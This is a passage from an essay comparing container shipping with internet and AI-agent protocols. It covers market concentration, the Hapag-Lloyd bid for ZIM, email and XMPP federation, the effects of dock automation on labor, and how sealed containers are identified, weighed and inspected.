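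The first figure is probably too low and the second too high. Alliance members still set their own prices and compete for customers, and Container News notes that they don't put their whole fleets into joint services. Ocean Alliance partners coordinate schedules on the main east–west routes but generally avoid mixing their ships on one service, according to Alphaliner (2026). But a line that shares a schedule with its rivals can't easily add ships on its own to win customers from them. UNCTAD expects alliances and coordinated capacity management to increasingly influence freight rates.

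The world total can also misrepresent a customer's options, because someone shipping from Shanghai to Rotterdam can't use a line that only crosses the Pacific. According to UNCTAD, in April 2025 the Ocean Alliance had 39% of scheduled capacity between the Far East and Europe, Gemini 24%, MSC 18% and the Premier Alliance 11%. If each alliance is counted as one firm, the index is about 2,550. On the transpacific, their shares were 28, 12, 14 and 12% respectively, and the same method gives about 1,300 before counting the smaller lines, which together held 28%.

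Hapag-Lloyd has bid $4.2 billion for ZIM. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares, so this one would add about 2 × 7.0 × 2.0 = 28 points worldwide, far below the 100-point threshold. If Gemini counts as one firm, the increase is about 85. On the Far East–Europe trade it is about 96, close enough to the threshold that rounding in UNCTAD's shares could put it on either side.

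The bid's main obstacle has been political. Israel's defense minister opposed the sale on security grounds, Alphaliner reported in July 2026, although the plan would leave 16 ships with an Israeli investment firm. Market concentration has also drawn objections. Freight forwarders, who book cargo space for shippers, backed Brazilian authorities and Israeli legislators in questioning the deal, according to gCaptain's *Hapag-Lloyd's Zim Takeover Hits Regulatory Headwinds* (2026). Rhein-Zeitung's *Hapag-Lloyd setzt trotz israelischem Veto auf ZIM-Übernahme* (2026) reported that Hapag-Lloyd kept pursuing the deal despite an Israeli veto. In late September it urged the Israeli authorities to review improved terms, according to gCaptain's *Hapag-Lloyd Urges Israel to Review Improved Offer for Shipping Services Company ZIM* (2026).

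A high index doesn't prove that lines have stopped competing. Alphaliner expects about 9 million TEU of new ships in 2027 and 2028, more than a quarter of the present fleet, and warns of a possible market crash. These orders are some evidence of competition, because firms that had agreed to keep capacity scarce would be unlikely to order so many ships, but Otani found that the old cartels' profits also encouraged shipbuilding. Lines can also hold back ships they already own. UNCTAD reports that they canceled more than 80 Pacific sailings in April 2025, after the United States announced new tariffs, compared with 51 in May 2020, during the pandemic.

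### Who makes the boxes

Any factory can build a container to ISO's specification, but Carl Bentzel, then a member of the US Federal Maritime Commission, reported in 2022 that Chinese manufacturers made more than 95% of the world's containers, with a few large firms dominating production. The standard probably contributed to this, because customers buy interchangeable containers on price, and the cheapest producer can supply the whole world. Location matters too, because a container built near China's export factories can earn money on its first voyage, while one built in a country with few exports has to travel empty to its first cargo.

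In 2022 the largest container manufacturer, China International Marine Containers (CIMC), dropped its plan to buy Maersk's refrigerated-container business after an investigation by the US Justice Department. The department said the deal would have combined two of the world's four suppliers of refrigerated containers.

US prosecutors have charged half a dozen container manufacturers and their top executives with price-fixing, and civil lawsuits followed within weeks, according to The Maritime Executive's *Civil Lawsuits Follow Criminal Charges Against Container Manufacturers*. If the allegations are true, an open specification did not prevent collusion even among the companies that make the standardized containers. A cartel is workable only with few members, and an open specification does not keep the number of producers high.

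### Email is open, but a few companies handle much of it

Email's delivery protocol, SMTP, lets a university, a shop or a private person run a mail server and reach people on any other. Many organizations ran their own servers in the 1990s, but most now pay a provider or use a free service.

In *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021), Liu, Akiwate and colleagues measured who runs email for internet domains. Every domain that receives email publishes a record naming its mail server, but the name can hide an outside provider, because a company can give the provider's server a name under its own domain. The researchers therefore also checked the servers' security certificates and the text with which they greet incoming connections. Among popular web domains, Google handled mail for more than a quarter and Microsoft for about a tenth. The share of domains that ran their own mail fell over the four years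 studied.

This method counts each domain once, so gmail.com, with its huge number of personal mailboxes, has the same weight as a small firm's domain. Personal mail is therefore likely to be more concentrated than these figures suggest.

Spam is one reason for the shift. A large provider sees enough mail to recognize new spam quickly and can spread the cost of filtering across all its customers. It can also hurt a small server badly by mistaking its messages for spam, while a small server that makes the same mistake does the large provider little damage. Protocols for verifying a sender's domain, which came decades after SMTP, made running a server even more complicated.

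### Google Talk and XMPP

Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in 2005 using XMPP, an open protocol for instant messaging. In early 2006, Google connected the service to other XMPP servers, so someone with a Google account could chat with a colleague whose company ran its own server, much as with email. Such connections between independently run servers are called federation.

In May 2013 Google introduced Hangouts to replace Talk. Hangouts did not support federation, so users who moved to it could no longer exchange messages with people on outside servers. Earlier that year Google had restricted chat invitations from outside servers, which spammers were using. Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, complained publicly that Microsoft had connected its own service to Google's users without giving Google the same access.

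When a large service leaves a federated network, its users lose far fewer contacts than the users of small services do. Suppose a chat network has 100 users, 90 on one company's service and 10 on small servers. If the company disconnects, each of its users loses 10 of 99 possible contacts, while each person on a small server loses 90. The small servers' users have a strong reason to move to the large service, so disconnecting can win customers. XMPP did not prevent this, and A2A does not require a company that supports the protocol to accept tasks from other companies' agents.

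Like Google, WhatsApp and Facebook used XMPP without connecting to other companies' services. WhatsApp built its messaging on a modified version of the protocol but ran it as a closed service. Facebook let users connect to its chat with XMPP software for several years but never let other companies' servers exchange messages with its own.

### What a standards body can do about concentration

*Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023), by Mark Nottingham, discusses both cases. Nottingham is a longtime contributor to web standards at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that writes most internet protocols. The document was published as RFC 9518, in the same series as internet standards, but it is an independent contribution and not an IETF position. Nottingham defines centralization as one party or a small group having exclusive power to observe,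 control or profit from an internet function.

Nottingham argues that standards bodies can do little to prevent centralization. A standard can remove the technical need for a central operator without giving anyone a reason to avoid one. Adoption is voluntary, so standards bodies can't make a company federate, as XMPP showed. Economic and legal pressures can also concentrate a function that the protocol left open to everyone, as happened with email.

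Standards bodies should therefore concentrate on what they can influence. They can write open standards for functions that only proprietary products provide so far, and make it easy to switch providers. They can limit the power a protocol gives to intermediaries, for example by having it encrypt messages so the companies carrying them can't read them. They can also be careful with optional extensions, because a dominant company can use them to add features that work only with its own products.

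Nottingham's argument uses examples, which show that standards can fail to prevent concentration but not how often they do. Shipping adds a supporting example from outside the internet, since ISO's specification made it easy to switch lines but did not stop the mergers. Shipping also suggests that a standard can do more when combined with law. The 1984 Shipping Act could hardly have made lines compete on price if customers had needed new containers to switch lines.

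### Would closed standards have been worse?

Closed standards might have concentrated these markets further, so concentration alone doesn't show that open standards failed. Before 1966, for example, incompatible containers tied a customer's goods to one shipping line's ships. If Sea-Land had kept its patents and its design had still become the standard, it could have charged every rival a fee or refused them altogether. The companies that started in the 1970s would then have needed permission from the firm they meant to challenge.

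Open standards may also have reduced the number of shipping companies. Incompatible containers divided the world into small markets and gave lines with unusual equipment, such as Grace Line, some protection from outsiders. The common container removed that protection and let the lines with the largest ships compete everywhere. Under closed standards, more companies might have survived worldwide, but customers might have had fewer to choose from on each route. We can't check this because there is no second container industry to compare.

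Messaging comes closer to a controlled comparison, because email stayed open while the most popular chat services did not. Both markets are concentrated, but leaving an email provider is easier. A company that owns its domain can move its mail from Google to another provider, keep its addresses and still write to everyone who uses Gmail. A person who leaves WhatsApp can no longer message its users unless their new app has an agreement to connect. Such agreements are available only in Europe, where the Digital Markets Act requires Meta to let rival services connect to WhatsApp on request.

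## What happened to dock workers, and what does it suggest for work that agents take over?

Containers removed most of the work of loading and unloading ships, and dock jobs disappeared with it. How fast this happened, and who lost out, depended on what the unions had negotiated. Workers with recognized status on the docks mostly kept an income or left with a payment. Workers without that status, and people who would have been hired later, got much less.

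### How much work disappeared

*The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, a page of West Coast union history from Waterfront Action, says that containers cut the labor needed to handle a ship thirteenfold, from 11,088 hours to about 850. The page names no ship and credits a book, *Men and Machines*, whose co-author Louis Goldblatt was an officer of the dockworkers' union. The higher figure is credible because it is within 5% of the 10,584 hours that a conventional ship took at Houston in 1958. The container ship in that comparison took only 588 hours, but it was small.

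Total hours fell much less. In Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, the following figures come from the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), the West Coast employers' group:

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per hour | Labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.13 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.89 | $5.02 |
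| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $6.94 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $15.53 | $3.31 |

Each hour of work moved 5.6 times as much cargo in 1977 as in 1960, but hours fell by only half because the ports handled nearly three times the tonnage. The productivity gain is smaller than thirteenfold partly because the figures cover all general cargo, including what still moved piece by piece. Some of the gain came from changes in work rules. After adjusting for consumer prices, which roughly doubled over the period, labor cost per ton fell by about two-thirds. The real cost of an hour's labor rose by more than 80%, so the remaining work paid better.

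Counts of jobs are less consistent than counts of hours. On the West Coast, the union's contract covered about 18,000 workers in 1958, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966). The registered workforce was 9,120 by 1997, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *PMA Annual Report 1997* (1998), but the two counts may not include the same occupations. New York and New Jersey had 35,000 dockworkers in the 1950s and 3,500 in a later, undated count, according to the news site Capital & Main. In Britain, the number of dockworkers fell by more than 90% between 1961 and 2001, according to calculations from censuses and other official statistics in El-Sahli and Upward's *Off the Waterfront* (2017).

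### The West Coast sold its work rules

By the late 1950s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) had won rules that required extra men and extra handling. Each ship's hold customarily had eight men, four of whom rested while the other four worked. When cargo arrived on a pallet, workers had to set it down on the pier and move it to another pallet before loading it. For many goods, a single crane load could not exceed 2,100 pounds.

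In October 1960 the union gave up most of these rules in the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960). Employers could introduce machines, stop the repeated handling and reduce the minimum hold crew to four. They could also lift heavier loads wherever the method of work had changed. The union kept its right to object to unsafe work and to any "speed up" that put an onerous workload on an individual.

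In return, employers paid $29 million into a fund, with $1.5 million agreed in 1959 and then $5 million a year for five and a half years. Each year, $3 million was for early retirement, lump sums, and death and disability benefits. The other $2 million backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week, which applied if machines or new methods reduced the work but not if trade declined. The settlement also prohibited layoffs due to automation. One estimate that Keesling cites put the employers' net gain at $120 million by 1966, about four times the size of the fund.

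The guarantee was never needed, because average hours did not fall below 35 a week. In 1966 the 8,726 fully registered men who had been there from the start shared the unused money, receiving $1,223 each. The next contract put another $34.5 million into the fund and offered $13,000 to men who retired at 62 with 25 years' service, but the union gave up the pay guarantee. Over the next four years, hours on the coast fell by 26%, the kind of loss the guarantee had been meant to cover.

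### Who was left out

The fund covered only longshoremen and clerks who were "fully registered" in 1960. Fully registered longshoremen were called A men. B men, who were partially registered, chose from the jobs A men turned down. Casual workers, hired by the day, took what remained.

*B Men and Automation* (Weir, 1967) argues that B men, casuals and the younger men who became A men after 1960 together moved nearly half the cargo that paid for the fund and received nothing from it. B men paid union dues but had no vote. In 1963 the union and employers removed 82 of them from the San Francisco docks in secret proceedings, without telling them the charges. More than 80% of the 82 were Black. Weir was one of the 82 and writes as an opponent of the union's leadership, so readers should treat his account of its motives with caution. But the text of the agreement supports his claim about who could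 draw on the fund, and Lim, a historian of the San Francisco docks, also describes the dismissals as without just cause. The men's legal battle against the union and the employers lasted 17 years.

The exclusion made the bargain easier to reach. Employers could limit the cost by promising security only to a fixed group that would shrink as men retired, and the A men could accept machines because others bore more of the risk.

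### The 1971 strike

On July 1, 1971, about 15,000 ILWU members began the first coastwide strike in 23 years. Their three main complaints about containers were that they had no guarantee of work or pay, that the work of packing and unpacking containers was moving to inland warehouses staffed by the Teamsters union, and that employers kept the same skilled men on steady assignments outside the union's hiring hall. President Nixon obtained an 80-day injunction in October, but the strike resumed in January. It closed the ports for 134 days in all.

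The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975* reports that the settlement guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18 hours, though employers capped their liability at $5.2 million a year. Employers also agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that anyone outside the union packed or unpacked within 50 miles of a port. Freight forwarders who used Teamsters complained to the National Labor Relations Board, and in May 1972 a federal judge ruled the payment illegal. A court could undo a protection that the union and employers had agreed to because it affected companies that had not signed the contract.

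### The East Coast demanded a guaranteed income

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represents dockworkers from Maine to Texas, resisted containers for longer. In 1958 its New York members refused to handle containers that other workers had filled away from the pier. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972), arbitrators ruled in 1960 that New York employers could use containers but had to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 a ton, depending on how much of the ship was fitted for containers.

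The union kept its standard crew of 20 men until 1965, when it settled a strike by agreeing to cut crews to 17 by October 1967. In return, employers guaranteed eligible men 1,600 hours of work or pay a year. A two-month strike in 1968 and 1969 raised the New York guarantee to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week. The guaranteed annual income topped up a man's wages and unemployment benefits to a set minimum, as Mahoney, a federal appeals judge, later explained. To get credit for a day without work, a man had to report to a hiring center. The Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report 1979-1980* describes a longshoreman who lost his registration for sending a friend in his place.

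Other ports could not or would not match New York's guarantee. In 1969 Philadelphia and Baltimore guaranteed 1,800 hours, and Hampton Roads, Virginia, guaranteed 1,600. By the mid-1980s the guarantee ranged from 2,080 hours in New York to none in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes*. The article linked the issue to fierce competition among the ports. A port with a generous guarantee had higher costs, and a standard container could go to a cheaper port nearby.

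The guarantee lasted far longer than the West Coast fund. Levinson (2012), in *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, reports that in 2005 New York longshoremen were still receiving money from a tax on containers for work that containers had supposedly displaced decades earlier. The port's 2004–2010 contract, NYSA-ILA's *NYSA ILA NY Agreement 2004 2010*, lists separate funds for guaranteed income and container royalties.

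Employment fell sharply on both coasts, and it is hard to say which union made the better bargain. Levinson credits the 1960 agreement with turning Los Angeles and Long Beach into the country's largest container ports, which helped the ILWU keep jobs. But those ports also benefited from growing trade with Asia, which the unions could not control through their contracts.

Both unions are still negotiating over machines. The people who negotiated the 1960 agreement did not foresee that clerks at computers would take over planning loads and checking cargo from longshoremen. In 2012 a strike by a few hundred clerks in Southern California affected about $1 billion of trade a day, because thousands of dockworkers honored their picket lines.

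The International Longshoremen's Association struck for three days in October 2024. Bowman (2025), in *What Price for Labor Peace on the Docks?*, reports that the resulting six-year contract raises wages by 62% and forbids equipment "devoid of human interaction," which keeps out driverless trucks and fully automated cranes. Employers may install semi-automated cranes if they add one job for each. Nearly 99% of the members who voted approved the contract. Its limits on automation don't bind ports elsewhere, including West Coast ports that already use some automated equipment.

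### What job guarantees did for British dockers

The best evidence on what happened to individual workers comes from Britain. From 1972, an agreement barred compulsory redundancy for registered dockers. If an employer closed, another had to take the men on. Margaret Thatcher's government abolished the registration scheme in 1989, and by 1992 employers had made more than 7,200 dockers redundant.

El-Sahli and Upward followed a 1% sample of the population of England and Wales through the censuses from 1971 to 2011. They matched 361 men who were dockers in 1971 with 11,886 manual workers of similar age, skill and region. In 1981, while the guarantees were in force, dockers were more likely than the matched men to have a job. After 1989 the two groups differed little.

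This doesn't mean dockers did well. El-Sahli and Upward point out in their summary of the study, *Dockworkers and the introduction of containers in UK shipping* (LSE Business Review, 2017), that unskilled men in general fared very badly from the 1970s on, so dockers did only "no worse." The data also don't include earnings and begin in 1971, when about a third of dockers had already left.

A drawback of the guarantees was that they applied only at ports in the scheme. Felixstowe, which was outside it, grew within a few years into Britain's largest container port. In districts that had a major port in the 1960s, the employment rate fell by 4.1 percentage points relative to other districts between 1961 and 2011. We can't attribute all of that gap to containers, because some of these districts might have declined anyway. But the gap suggests that the guarantees for dockers did little for nearby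 warehouse and factory workers.

### What the internet did to work

Internet protocols have no equivalent of the dock records. No single occupation depended on the old way of sending data, and the protocols spread together with cheaper computers and better software, so their effect is hard to isolate.

The clearest change was that companies could buy office services from abroad. A bank could send its accounts to Bangalore as easily as to another floor of its building. India's technology and business-services industry now employs more than five million people, according to its trade association, Nasscom. The economist Alan Blinder estimated in 2007 that 22 to 29% of American jobs could move abroad, which has often been misread as a forecast of how many would.

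Offshoring was also harder to bargain over than containerization. Every container passed through a port, where a union could stop it. Unions have no similar place to stop a file sent to an office in another country, and they won't have one for work that agents send to one another.

### Is AI already reducing employment?

Studies of AI's effect on employment have reached different results. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, while employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or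 hours. The Danish study covered workers who already had jobs, so it could have missed young people whom companies didn't hire.

Both studies also largely predate the agents now in use, which can finish much longer tasks than the chatbots of 2023 and 2024. Neither measured the effect of an agent protocol, and there may not be much to measure yet, since there is little proven A2A traffic between companies. If the protocols do change employment, one likely area is work that passes information between companies, such as entering a supplier's order, chasing an invoice or booking freight. This is an inference from what the protocols do, and AI models could remove the same jobs without the protocols.

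If AI mainly reduces the hiring of young people, as the American payroll study suggests, the dock bargains are a poor model of protection. They covered "present" workers and let the group shrink as men left. A similar contract for office workers might protect current staff but do nothing for graduates seeking a first job. Dock unions also had unusual power, because a strike could close a port. If a company's clerks went on strike, it could send their tasks to another firm's agents, and a common protocol would make that easier.

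### Can a standard do anything for workers?

ISO's container specification did not cover labor. Everything dockworkers gained came from contracts, arbitration or national law, often after a strike. This supports the objection that labor questions don't belong in an agent protocol either. Engineers who write message formats have no mandate from workers and cannot enforce promises about jobs. Labor law also differs from country to country, and a protocol that included labor rules would lose adopters to one that did not.

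The objection is sound for wages, layoffs and retraining, but weaker for facts that a contract might depend on. Suppose a union and an insurer agree that a person must review every rejected claim, and the insurer then delegates claims to another company's agent over A2A. The protocol is designed to hide how that agent works, so neither the insurer nor the union can tell from the messages whether anyone reviewed a claim. An optional field could state whether a person reviewed it, without requiring the review. The other company could fill in the field falsely, so it would be useful only if a contract or law punished false statements.

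The container levy would be harder to copy for agents. A container physically passes through a port, and its cargo can be weighed. An A2A task can be a one-line question or a month of research, and a company could combine a thousand tasks into one to pay less. It could also move the work to a country without the levy, much as shippers could move cargo to ports that didn't guarantee dock workers an income.

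Unions already take part in some AI standards. European Union law requires the region's standards bodies to encourage participation by groups that represent social interests, and the EU helps fund that participation. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) takes part in the joint committee of two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, that is writing standards for the EU's AI Act. It can comment on drafts, but national standards bodies vote on them. Those standards cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, not the messages that agents exchange. Anyone can propose a change to A2A or MCP on GitHub, but neither project reserves a place for workers' representatives. A union that wanted a protocol to include a field for human review would have to persuade the companies that maintain it, or win the requirement in a contract or law, which engineers would then implement.

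## How is a sealed container identified and checked?

Each sealed container has an identifying number painted on its side. Officials open very few containers and mostly rely on what other people have declared about them. Dockworkers who loaded goods piece by piece could see what they were handling. A sealed container moves faster because it stays closed, but this also helps smugglers and hides shippers' careless mistakes in packing or describing their cargo.

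Governments and industry have added protections since about 1970. Most were retrofits, meaning they were added to a standard already in wide use.

### The number on the side

Once shipping lines leased containers and ports handled boxes from many owners, they needed a reliable way to tell who owned each box. In 1970 the Paris-based Bureau International des Containers (BIC) began publishing a register of owner codes. ISO adopted the register in 1972 as part of its marking standard, now ISO 6346. Only registered codes may identify containers in international transport and customs documents, according to BIC's *The International Register of Container Owner Codes*. BIC now has more than 2,400 members in over 126 countries.

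A container number has three letters for the owner, one for the type of equipment (U for a freight container), six digits that the owner chooses, and a check digit. To work out the check digit for CSQU305438, give each letter a value, starting with A = 10 and skipping 11, 22 and 33. Digits keep their own value. Then multiply the ten values by 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512:

| Character | C | S | Q | U | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
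|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 13 | 30 | 28 | 32 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
| Product | 13 | 60 | 112 | 256 | 48 | 0 | 320 | 512 | 768 | 4,096 |

The products add up to 6,185. Dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 3, so the check digit is 3 and the full number is CSQU3054383. A remainder of 10 becomes a check digit of 0, though the standard advises owners to avoid serial numbers that produce that remainder.

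Suppose a clerk types 9 instead of 8 as the last digit of the serial number. The sum rises by 512 to 6,697, the remainder becomes 9, and the computer rejects the number. Any single wrong digit changes the remainder, because two digits differ by at most 9 and no weight is a multiple of 11. Swapping two neighboring digits of the serial number also changes the remainder, for the same reason. Such errors get through only if they turn a remainder of 0 into 10 or the reverse. The test is weaker for letters. C is worth 13 and M is worth 24, which is 11 more, so MSQU3054383 also passes.

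The check digit doesn't stop forgers, because anyone can calculate it. BIC's *Container Check Digit Calculator*, a public web page, explains that the digit catches data-entry errors and misreadings by cameras, and it will generate 25 check digits at a time. A forger can also copy the number of a genuine container. According to a report on Europol's findings in the magazine Southworld, traffickers wait until customs has scanned a container, then put its registration details on a replica, which avoids inspection. The number contains no secret that only the owner knows, and the same gap matters when an AI agent has to prove who it is.

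### The safety plate

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began studying the safety of container transport in 1967, as container ships were spreading. IMO's *International Convention for Safe Containers (CSC)* describes the resulting treaty, which was adopted on December 2, 1972 and took effect on September 6, 1977. A government, or an organization acting for it, approves a container after strength tests, and the manufacturer then attaches a metal plate with the technical data. Other member countries should accept the plate, so an approved container can cross borders with few further safety checks.

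The plate certifies the container as built, and the owner must have the container re-examined periodically. Later amendments suggest where this system fell short. According to IMO's *1972 Convention for Safe Containers (CSC 1972)*, changes adopted in 1991 aimed to prevent misleading weight markings and ensure that owners removed plates that were no longer valid. Specific measures for officers deciding whether to stop a damaged container took effect only in 2012, 35 years after the treaty did.

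The containers themselves seem to be sound. In 2024, inspectors in seven countries found structural faults in 63 of 77,688 containers, or about 0.08%, according to *WSC report reveals 11.39% deficiency rate found by government cargo inspection programmes*, from the cargo handlers' association ICHCA. They found faulty placards or markings on 4,373 and badly stowed or secured cargo in 4,125. The inspections focus on dangerous goods, so officers may miss some structural damage, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. A manufacturer can test a design once and build thousands of containers to it, while the contents change with every trip.

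### Seals

After loading a container, the shipper closes the doors with a numbered seal and enters the number in the shipping documents. Anyone who receives the container can check that the numbers match and look for damage. ISO published a provisional specification for seals in 2003, as governments tightened cargo security after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It published a full standard, ISO 17712, in 2010. The standard defines three grades, and the highest must withstand a pull of 10 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of one ton. Since October 2008, the United States has required seals of that grade on loaded containers arriving by sea.

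Thieves can get around a strong seal by removing the door hardware around it, or by cutting it off and fitting a duplicate with the same number. In a common smuggling method, corrupt workers at the port of departure open a container, put bags of cocaine just inside the doors and reseal it. Accomplices at the destination take the bags out before the customer collects the goods.

Even a perfect seal only protects against tampering by people other than the shipper. If the shipper packs contraband and seals the container properly, the seal will still arrive intact.

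### Declarations before loading

After September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists could send a nuclear or radioactive weapon in a container and that inspecting it on arrival would be too late. In January 2002 the US Customs Service launched the Container Security Initiative, which stations American officers at foreign ports. The officers pick out suspicious containers bound for the United States and ask the local customs service to examine them before loading. The program now covers about 60 ports.

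The officers needed information earlier to choose which containers to check. A rule that took effect in December 2002 requires shipping lines to send US Customs a description of the cargo 24 hours before loading it abroad. Customs no longer accepts vague entries such as "freight of all kinds". The European Union later adopted a similar requirement.

These rules give officials time to compare a description with the shipper's history, the route and the price of the goods. But most of the information still comes from the people who sent the cargo, so a plausible lie is hard to detect.

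### Verified weight

Weight is one of the few things a port can measure about a container without opening it. Shippers often got it wrong or lied about it. In January 2007, the hull of the container ship MSC Napoli failed in the English Channel, and a salvage team later beached the ship on the coast of Devon. Investigators weighed 660 containers that had stayed dry on deck. About 20% differed from their declared weight by more than three tonnes, and the largest difference was 20 tonnes. A weak hull was the main cause of the accident, but wrong weights also make it harder to load a ship safely.

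Since July 1, 2016, an amendment to the main treaty on safety at sea has barred ships from loading a packed container without a verified weight from the shipper. The shipper can weigh the packed container, or weigh everything that goes into it and add the weight of the empty container. The second method relies on the shipper's records, and the treaty doesn't require ports to check the result.

A weight check can reveal drugs that smugglers have hidden in someone else's cargo. *Inside Job*, an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, describes a container of ornamental plants that Costa Rican police stopped because its weight did not match the declared figure. They found 5,048 packages inside, most containing pure cocaine. Nobody accused the plant company of wrongdoing. The traffickers did not control its paperwork, so they could not change the declared weight.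 A shipper who was part of the plot could have declared a weight that included the drugs.

### Why nobody scans every container

In August 2007 the US Congress tried to end the reliance on paperwork by passing a law that required every US-bound container to go through imaging and radiation scanners at a foreign port before loading. The deadline was July 2012.

No port outside a small pilot tried to scan all its US-bound cargo. In the pilot, officials scanned most US-bound containers at a few small ports, but only a small share at large ports such as Hong Kong. Many containers at big hubs move from one ship to another without passing through a gate where they could be scanned. Equipment also broke down, and someone had to examine the images. Homeland Security estimated that about 2,100 lanes would need scanners at about $8 million each, or $16.8 billion in total. The law didn't settle who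 would pay. Foreign governments objected, and some asked whether the United States would scan its own exports in return.

The law lets the secretary of homeland security postpone the deadline by two years at a time if at least two of six conditions apply, such as unsuitable ports or serious disruption to trade. Janet Napolitano did so in 2012, and later secretaries renewed the extension. The United States does screen nearly all arriving containers for radiation at its own ports, which is simpler because one government controls the gates and pays for the equipment. Congress could require inspections at foreign ports but had no authority over those ports.

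### Stolen release codes

To collect a container, a trucker needs a release code, or PIN, which the shipping line issues once the customer has paid for transport. In 2018 the authorities in Rotterdam noticed a spike in reports of containers that had disappeared, turned up in unexpected places or gone to the wrong address, according to OCCRP. Criminals had obtained the codes and were driving away with containers in which accomplices had hidden drugs.

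The method spread because it needs few people. Smugglers who remove drugs inside a terminal may have to bribe several workers. With a stolen code, they need only one corrupt insider with access to it and a collection team, which earns 7 to 15% of the shipment's value, according to Port Technology's *Criminal networks targeting major ports for infiltration and control*, a summary of a Europol report. Europol estimates that traffickers have used such codes to move at least 200 tonnes of cocaine through Antwerp and Rotterdam.

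The protections on the container itself would not have caught this, because the number was genuine, the plate was valid and the seal could be intact. The method worked because the terminal handed the box to anyone with the right code, without checking that the customer had sent them. Antwerp and Rotterdam have since introduced systems in which the right to collect a container passes electronically between identified companies. Copying a code is no longer enough, though traffickers can still corrupt one of those companies.

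### Misdeclared cargo and fires

A 1960 conference on safety at sea asked for common rules on dangerous goods. IMO adopted a code in 1965 and made it mandatory in 2004. Shippers must declare and label hazardous cargo so that the shipping line can stow it away from heat and from goods that react with it, and so that the crew knows what is burning if a fire starts.

Shipping goods declared as dangerous costs more, which gives shippers a reason to lie. Some have labeled fireworks as toys and lithium-ion batteries as computer parts, according to the *Safety and Shipping Review 2026* (2026) by the marine insurer Allianz Commercial. One of the insurer's consultants thinks much of the mislabeling comes from ignorance. If mislabeled cargo starts a fire and the shipowner spends money to save the ship, the owners of the cargo on board have to share the cost, sometimes up to half the value of their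 goods.

Fires break out on container ships about every 17 days, according to Allianz figures reported in Schuler's (2026) gCaptain article, *Containership Fire Breaks Out Every 17 Days as Misdeclared Cargo Remains Major*. It is less certain how many of these fires misdeclared cargo causes. Allianz Commercial links a quarter of cargo-related incidents to misdeclared cargo, but it cites unnamed industry reports, and not every such incident is a fire. Its count of 218 fires and explosions in 2025 covers all types of ship, so we can't tell from either figure how many container fires correct declarations would have prevented.

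A shipper can also legally leave a hazard undeclared. The code exempts small lithium batteries from some requirements but doesn't limit how many may travel in one container. A container of about 4,200 laptops can travel without a dangerous-goods declaration even though the batteries can hold 416 kilowatt-hours, as much as three or four electric cars (Schuler, 2026, *World Shipping Council Calls for IMO Action on Lithium Battery Cargo Safety*). In September 2026, the World Shipping Council, which represents the shipping lines, proposed requiring shippers to declare such batteries above a set amount per container.

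The lines have also begun to screen bookings with software that looks for keywords, unusual trade patterns and other warning signs. The software flagged one shipment booked as "hand tools", which turned out to contain battery-powered tools. Somebody still has to open the container or question the shipper to find out whether a flagged description is wrong.

### How many containers does anyone open?

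A label records what somebody claims, and a seal shows whether somebody has tampered with the doors. Only an inspection checks what is inside, and inspections are rare. The seven governments that reported safety checks to the IMO for 2025 inspected 93,079 cargo units and found faults in 9,645, or 10.36%, according to *One in Ten Inspected Cargo Units Found With Safety Deficiencies* (Schuler, 2026). The industry moves an estimated 250 million containers a year, so the reported checks cover about one container in 2,700.

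That share understates total inspections because most governments don't report theirs and customs searches for drugs are counted separately. In the European Union, authorities can physically inspect 2 to 10% of the more than 90 million containers that ports handle each year, according to eucrim's *Criminal Infiltration of EU Ports*. A few percent is a reasonable guess for the world, but nobody has measured it.

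The fault rate among inspected containers can be applied to all containers only if inspectors choose at random. The Maritime Executive's *WSC Warns 11 Percent of Containers Have Safety Issues* (2025) applied the previous year's rate to all 250 million containers and arrived at 27.5 million with faults. In 2024 one country reported faults in 54.97% of the containers it inspected, probably more because of how its officers chose them than because of its cargo. For the same reason, the rise in the World Shipping Council's reported rate from 6.54% in 2019 to 11.39% in 2024 may reflect better targeting as well as worse packing.

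Far fewer inspections could be enough to estimate the share of containers with faults if the containers were chosen at random. If that share were 10%, a random sample of 10,000 would give an estimate within about 0.6 percentage points of it, 19 times out of 20. Governments have little reason to do this, because every random check uses time that officers could spend on a suspicious container.

But officers decide which containers are suspicious largely from the declarations, so a false description that looks ordinary can also keep a container from being opened. According to eucrim, drug networks look for shipments that authorities are less likely to inspect.

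## What did the internet's protocols leave out, and what did it cost to add it later?

The internet's early protocols gave a receiving computer no reliable way to check who had sent a message. Clark (1988), in *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, explains much of the reason. Clark, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the protocols, listed seven goals in order of importance. The network had to:

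1. keep working when parts of it failed
2. support several types of communication service
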